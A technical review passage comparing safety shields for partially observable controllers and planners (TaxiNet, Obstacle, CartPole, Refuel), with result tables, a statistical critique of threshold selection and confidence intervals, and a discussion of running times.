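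The controller is a neural network that was trained without a shield and takes the last ten readings and actions as input. If the shield blocks its choice, the agent takes a random allowed action. A run counts as failed if it reaches a failure state, as stuck if the shield blocks every action, and as safe otherwise.

Scarbro and Mangal tried nine thresholds β from 0.50 to 0.95 for each shield that uses a threshold, with 200 runs per condition. Under random sensor errors, each run draws a sensor model from within the intervals and uses it throughout. Under adversarial errors, every run uses the same sensor model, which a search algorithm picked from within the intervals to make the controller fail as often as possible.

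### Settings with the fewest failures

The table gives the percentage of failed and stuck runs at the threshold where each shield failed least.

| Benchmark | Shield | Failed, random | Stuck, random | Failed, adversarial | Stuck, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Single-belief | 35.5 | 15.5 | 37.5 | 14 |
| | Belief-set | 25.5 | 21.5 | 27 | 34.5 |
| | Sampled | 26.5 | 26.5 | 34.5 | 22 |
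| | Observation | 8.5 | 91.5 | 8.5 | 91.5 |
| | Support-based | 9 | 91 | 3.5 | 96.5 |
| Obstacle | Single-belief | 16 | 52.5 | 12 | 56.5 |
| | Belief-set | 5.5 | 80.5 | 7.5 | 78.5 |
| | Sampled | 8.5 | 86 | 8.5 | 79 |
| | Observation | 1 | 99 | 2 | 98 |
| | Support-based | 1 | 99 | 2 | 98 |
| CartPole | Single-belief | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| | Sampled | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| | Observation | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
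| | Support-based | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Refuel | Single-belief | 0 | 84 | 0 | 58.5 |
| | Sampled | 0 | 100 | 0 | 89 |
| | Observation | 0 | 97.5 | 0.5 | 94.5 |

Under random errors on TaxiNet, the belief-set shield failed in 10 fewer runs per hundred than the single-belief shield. On Obstacle, it cut failures by about two-thirds but got stuck so often that it finished only 14 per cent of runs safely, compared with 31.5 per cent for the single-belief shield.

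On CartPole, the choice of shield hardly matters because a single reading almost identifies the state, leaving little uncertainty for the rules to treat differently. The number of labels does not reliably indicate how much uncertainty remains. TaxiNet also has one label per state, but its network confuses them often enough that several positions remain plausible after a reading.

The observation and support-based shields had the lowest failure rates on TaxiNet and Obstacle, but none of their runs finished safely; each one either got stuck or failed. The support-based shield has no winning set on TaxiNet, so it should stop each run before it can fail. It is unclear why 9 per cent of runs failed anyway.

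### Settings with the most safe runs

The ranking changes if the designer picks the threshold at which the most runs finish safely. These are the results under random errors, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Shield | β | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Single-belief | 0.90 | 36 | 1 | 63 |
| | Sampled | 0.65 | 39 | 1 | 60 |
| | Belief-set | 0.90 | 25.5 | 21.5 | 53 |
| | Observation | 0.85 | 64 | 0 | 36 |
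| Obstacle | Single-belief | 0.90 | 30 | 28 | 42 |
| | Sampled | 0.85 | 21.5 | 46 | 32.5 |
| | Belief-set | 0.80 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 31 |
| | Observation | 0.90 | 12.5 | 78 | 9.5 |
| Refuel | Observation | 0.50 | 3 | 0 | 97 |
| | Single-belief | 0.50 | 0.5 | 37.5 | 62 |
| | Sampled | 0.60 | 0.5 | 81 | 18.5 |

The single-belief shield now performs best on TaxiNet and Obstacle. On Refuel, the observation shield finished 97 per cent of runs safely, although it uses only the latest reading. The tables do not include results for the controller without a shield, so the controller may already have been this good and the shield may have rarely intervened.

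Which shield is better depends on how bad a stuck run is compared with a failure. On TaxiNet, replacing the single-belief shield with the belief-set shield at β = 0.90 avoids 10.5 failures per hundred runs and adds 20.5 stuck runs, so the change is worthwhile if a stuck run is less than about half as bad as a failure. The ratio is nearly the same on Obstacle, where moving from the setting at which the single-belief shield finishes safely most often to the setting at which the belief-set shield fails least avoids 24.5 failures and adds 52.5 stuck runs. A stuck run will often be less than half as bad as a failure for a ground robot that can stop and call an operator, but it may not be for an agent that has no safe way to stop.

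### The bound and the measured results

The formal bound for a run of H steps is βᴴ in these benchmarks. The table compares it with the share of runs in which the belief-set shield did not fail. Stuck runs count as non-failures because an agent can get stuck without leaving the safe set.

| Benchmark | β | Bound | Measured, random errors | Measured, adversarial errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 0.85 | 0.039 | 0.565 | 0.650 |
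| | 0.90 | 0.122 | 0.745 | 0.665 |
| | 0.95 | 0.358 | 0.660 | 0.730 |
| Obstacle | 0.85 | 0.017 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| | 0.90 | 0.072 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| | 0.95 | 0.277 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

All twelve measured values are well above the bound, which is low because it allows for the full risk of 1 − β at every step. A non-failure rate of 0.66 over 20 steps means an average risk of about 2 per cent per step, while β = 0.95 permits 5 per cent. On Obstacle, much of the difference comes from runs that got stuck before they could fail.

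The comparison does not test whether intervals learned from data contain the real sensor model. The simulation always draws its sensor model from inside the intervals, so the theorem's main condition holds automatically.

The bound is also a poor guide to choosing β. On TaxiNet, raising β from 0.90 to 0.95 nearly triples the bound, but the measured non-failure rate under random errors fell from 0.745 to 0.660.

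### How firm the ranking is

Scarbro and Mangal chose each shield's threshold after seeing the results and reported its failure rate from the same 200 runs. The lowest of several noisy rates tends to be lower than the true rate at that setting. This matters most for the belief-set shield on TaxiNet. It failed in 43.5, 25.5 and 34 per cent of runs at β = 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, and the headline comparison uses the 25.5 per cent rate.

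Comparing the two shields at equal thresholds partly avoids this problem. Each cell shows the percentages of TaxiNet runs that failed and that got stuck, in that order.

| β | Sensor errors | Single-belief | Belief-set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Random | 36 / 1 | 25.5 / 21.5 |
| 0.95 | Random | 35.5 / 15.5 | 34 / 26.5 |
| 0.90 | Adversarial | 38.5 / 1.5 | 33.5 / 20 |
| 0.95 | Adversarial | 37.5 / 14 | 27 / 34.5 |

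The belief-set shield's advantage ranges from 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points. Its failure rate averages 30 per cent over the four rows, against 37 per cent. I think this 7-point gap is a fairer estimate than the 10 points in the headline comparison.

Chance could explain why failures rose between β = 0.90 and 0.95. With 200 runs at each setting, a gap this large would appear about 6 per cent of the time if the true failure rates were equal. The rise could also be real, because a stricter shield overrides the controller more often, and the random action it substitutes may take the aircraft somewhere worse. A shield that instead chose the highest-scoring allowed action might behave differently.

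On TaxiNet under random errors, the lowest failure rates have 95 per cent confidence intervals of 29 to 43 per cent for the single-belief shield and 20 to 32 per cent for the belief-set shield. On Obstacle, the intervals are 11 to 22 per cent and 3 to 10 per cent, a clear difference. Under adversarial errors on Obstacle, the rates are 12 and 7.5 per cent. Scarbro and Mangal call this a clear improvement, but chance could produce a gap of 4.5 points. The text of their appendix also gives slightly different rates for Obstacle than the table does, such as a 3 per cent failure rate for the belief-set shield instead of 5.5.

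The gap narrows further in another TaxiNet test, in which Scarbro and Mangal varied the width of the sensor intervals over eight confidence levels. At β = 0.90 with adversarial errors, the belief-set shield's lowest failure rate was 27 per cent, with 19.5 per cent of runs stuck. The single-belief shield's lowest was 29.5 per cent, with only 0.5 per cent stuck, so it finished 70 per cent of runs safely. These figures are again the best of several. The adversarial search stays inside the intervals, so changing their width also changes the test, and a shield's best result may partly reflect a milder sensor model.

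The adversarial errors are not the worst possible ones. For most benchmarks, the search tried 100 sensor models and scored each on only five runs. On Obstacle, the single-belief shield failed less often under adversarial errors than under random ones (12 per cent against 16), as did the belief-set shield on TaxiNet at β = 0.95 (27 per cent against 34). The search also targeted the belief-set shield wherever that shield was practical to run, so a search aimed at the single-belief shield might have found errors that made it fail more often.

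### Errors the comparison does not separate

The single-belief, observation, belief-set and sampled shields all use the same state-level verdicts. As in the two-lane problem, these verdicts rest on the assumption that the agent will see the state when it next has to choose. The support-based shield avoids this assumption because its winning sets allow only for policies the agent can execute. But it also requires certainty, so comparing it with the other four does not isolate the effect of the assumption.

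In a shield, this assumption can lead to a stuck run, which is less obvious than a crash. The agent takes an action that passes the shield, and then no further action passes. At its lowest-failure setting, the single-belief shield got stuck in 52.5 per cent of runs on Obstacle and 84 per cent on Refuel. Some of these runs may have this cause, while in others the agent may never have had a safe route. The study's comparison cannot separate these cases, because the four shields treat the belief differently but use the same verdicts.

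A designer could separate them by running these four shields with verdicts computed for an executable policy. It would also help to know the best safety that any executable policy can achieve on each benchmark. Scarbro and Mangal suggest that the remaining failures on TaxiNet reflect the difficulty of the task, since a shield cannot recover information that the sensor never supplied. A solver that computes upper and lower bounds on V*, like the one by Ho and colleagues, could check this on a model with 16 states. If the best policy fails in a quarter of runs, a better shield could improve safety only slightly, but if it fails in a twentieth, all of these shields are far less safe than they could be.

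The simulations also draw each sensor reading independently given the state and the sensor model, so they do not test persistent errors, such as glare, that can make a Bayesian belief far too confident.

### Running times

On TaxiNet, the single-belief shield, which uses the average, takes 9.4 microseconds per decision, the sampled shield 21.2 milliseconds and the belief-set shield 83.1 milliseconds. The belief-set shield takes almost 9,000 times as long as the single-belief shield but can still make 12 decisions a second on a server processor. It was too slow to use on CartPole and Refuel. The sampled shield ran on all four benchmarks but took 384 milliseconds per decision on Refuel.

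The support-based shield takes only microseconds at run time because it does the heavy computation beforehand. On Refuel that computation was infeasible because hiding the crash and fuel readings leads to too many sets of possible states. Scarbro and Mangal recommend the single-belief shield as the default when computing time is limited, and the belief-set shield for small models where readings leave a lot of doubt about the current state.

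### Conformal shields on the taxiing task

In 2025, Scarbro and colleagues tested their conformal shield on a simulated wheeled robot that follows a taxiway's centre line. They placed the robot at random and collected 5,500 camera images. A network classifies each image into one of five positions and one of three headings, which gives 15 states. They used 60 per cent of the images to train the network, 15 per cent to calibrate the conformal sets and 15 per cent to test them.

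A model checker then computed the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and finishing for runs of up to 30 steps. Scarbro and colleagues varied the coverage of the sets (0.95, 0.99 and 0.995) and the risk limit λ (0.30, 0.20 and 0.10). They also considered agents that take a random allowed action, the safest one or the worst one. The baseline applied the same state-level shield to the network's single best guess. It never got stuck, because every state had at least one allowed action.

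The conformal shield generally failed less often than the baseline. At a coverage of 0.95, it also finished more runs. At 0.99 and 0.995, the sets were larger, and often no action was admissible in every member of a set. The shield then got stuck, so it finished fewer runs than the baseline.

The model checker's probabilities are exact for its model, but the model's sensor behaviour comes from 825 test images, or about 55 per state. If the network outputs a particular set for 1 in 100 of a state's images, a sample of 55 will contain no example of it more than half the time. The exact calculation therefore makes the results look more precise than they are, especially at a coverage of 0.995, where rare mistakes matter most.

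In 2026, Scarbro and Mangal compared this shield with their own on the same network's output. The belief-based shields use the network's best guess, and the conformal shield uses the network's prediction set. The results below are percentages under random errors.

| Shield | Failed, lowest-failure setting | Stuck, lowest-failure setting | Failed, most-safe setting | Stuck, most-safe setting | Safe, most-safe setting |
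|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-belief | 47 | 15 | 47 | 15 | 38 |
| Belief-set | 32 | 46 | 32 | 46 | 22 |
| Sampled | 48 | 26 | 50 | 21 | 29 |
| Conformal | 12.5 | 85.5 | 75 | 0 | 25 |

The single-belief shield finished 38 per cent of runs safely, more than the conformal shield did at any of the three coverages tested (0.95, 0.99 and 0.995). The conformal shield had the most safe runs at 0.95, where it never got stuck but finished only 25 per cent safely and failed in the rest. At 0.995 it failed least often, but finished only 2 per cent of runs safely. The results were similar with adversarial errors, where the single-belief shield finished 41 per cent of runs safely and the conformal shield 25.5 per cent.

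Scarbro and Mangal attribute the conformal shield's many stuck runs to the fact that it ignores the history and how likely each state is. The way it builds its sets may also contribute, because it combines every predicted position with every predicted heading. Two positions and two headings therefore give four states, even if the network has confused only two.

The conformal shield had 19.5 fewer failures and 39.5 more stuck runs per hundred runs than the belief-set shield, which is again about two extra stuck runs for each failure avoided.

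These numbers warrant some caution. The paper reports 200 runs for every entry, but the belief-based shields have confidence intervals as wide as 100 runs would give, and their rates are all whole percentages. The comparison also does not test whether the conformal sets keep their coverage once the shield changes which images the robot sees.

### Support-based shields in learning and planning

Support-based shields did much better in two studies whose sensor models let readings rule out more states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* tests them on six grid tasks with five learning algorithms. The table gives the results for one of the algorithms, REINFORCE, averaged over the six tasks. The agents trained for 5,000 episodes, each of which can contain at most one violation.

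| Use of the shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agent violated the specification in 63 per cent of its training episodes. Telling the agent which states were possible, without blocking any actions, helped it learn faster but did not keep it safe. Agents whose shield faded out gradually kept most of the benefit, probably because they still received some penalties for unsafe choices while the shield was mostly active.

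One of the six tasks is the original version of Obstacle, where an agent choosing actions at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield and reached the goal after about 47 with one. In Scarbro and Mangal's noisy version, the same kind of shield got stuck in 99 per cent of runs. In the original, the agent always learns correctly whether its current cell is a trap or the exit. Noise removes that certainty, and a support-based shield cannot use a reading that only makes a trap unlikely.

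The shield helped less in a task called Evade, where the agent must reach an exit before a faster robot catches it. An agent choosing at random reached the exit about 1 per cent of the time without the shield and 8 per cent with it. The collisions that the shield prevented were very unlikely anyway, so it had little effect on the agent's reward.

Sheng and colleagues ran the planner POMCP with and without support-based shields, using 40,000 simulations before each move and averaging each result over ten runs. The planner gains 1,000 points for reaching the goal and loses points for moves and mistakes. The table shows some of the tasks for which they could compute a shield for the whole model, with the grid's width in brackets.

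| Task | Unsafe visits, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, prior pruning | Return, on-the-fly backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle (9) | 1.9 | 974 | 944 | 962 |
| Refuel (6) | 20.4 | 861 | 796 | 940 |
| Refuel (9) | 40.0 | 742 | −262 | 905 |
| Rocksample (6) | 0.7 | 1,001 | 493 | 1,021 |

The shielded planners never visited an unsafe state. The high counts for Refuel without a shield probably come from repeated visits rather than dozens of separate accidents, since a robot with an empty battery stays where it is and may add a visit at every step.

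Prior pruning kept the robot safe but sometimes produced very low returns, because the planner scores an action partly by continuations that the shield will later block. On Refuel (9), removing those continuations through on-the-fly backtracking raised the return from −262 to 905. QMDP has a similar flaw, since it scores an action by later choices that depend on seeing the state.

Shielding added little to the planning time and sometimes reduced it by removing branches from the search. On Refuel (6), the time per move fell from 0.84 seconds to 0.14 with prior pruning and to 0.53 with on-the-fly backtracking. Computing the winning sets was harder. For three of the nine models, computing them for the whole model exceeded the one-hour limit, though the room-by-room method succeeded on all nine. Carr and colleagues report that their way of splitting the model keeps agents safe in environments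 two orders of magnitude larger than other model-based methods can handle.

Neither the reinforcement-learning study nor the planning study included a shield that uses a belief-weighted average, so they do not show whether an average would have done as well on these tasks. They also cannot confirm that the failure probability is exactly zero. The planning study had no unsafe visits in 300 shielded runs across all its shield variants, but if the true failure rate were the same in every condition, it could still be about 1 in 100.
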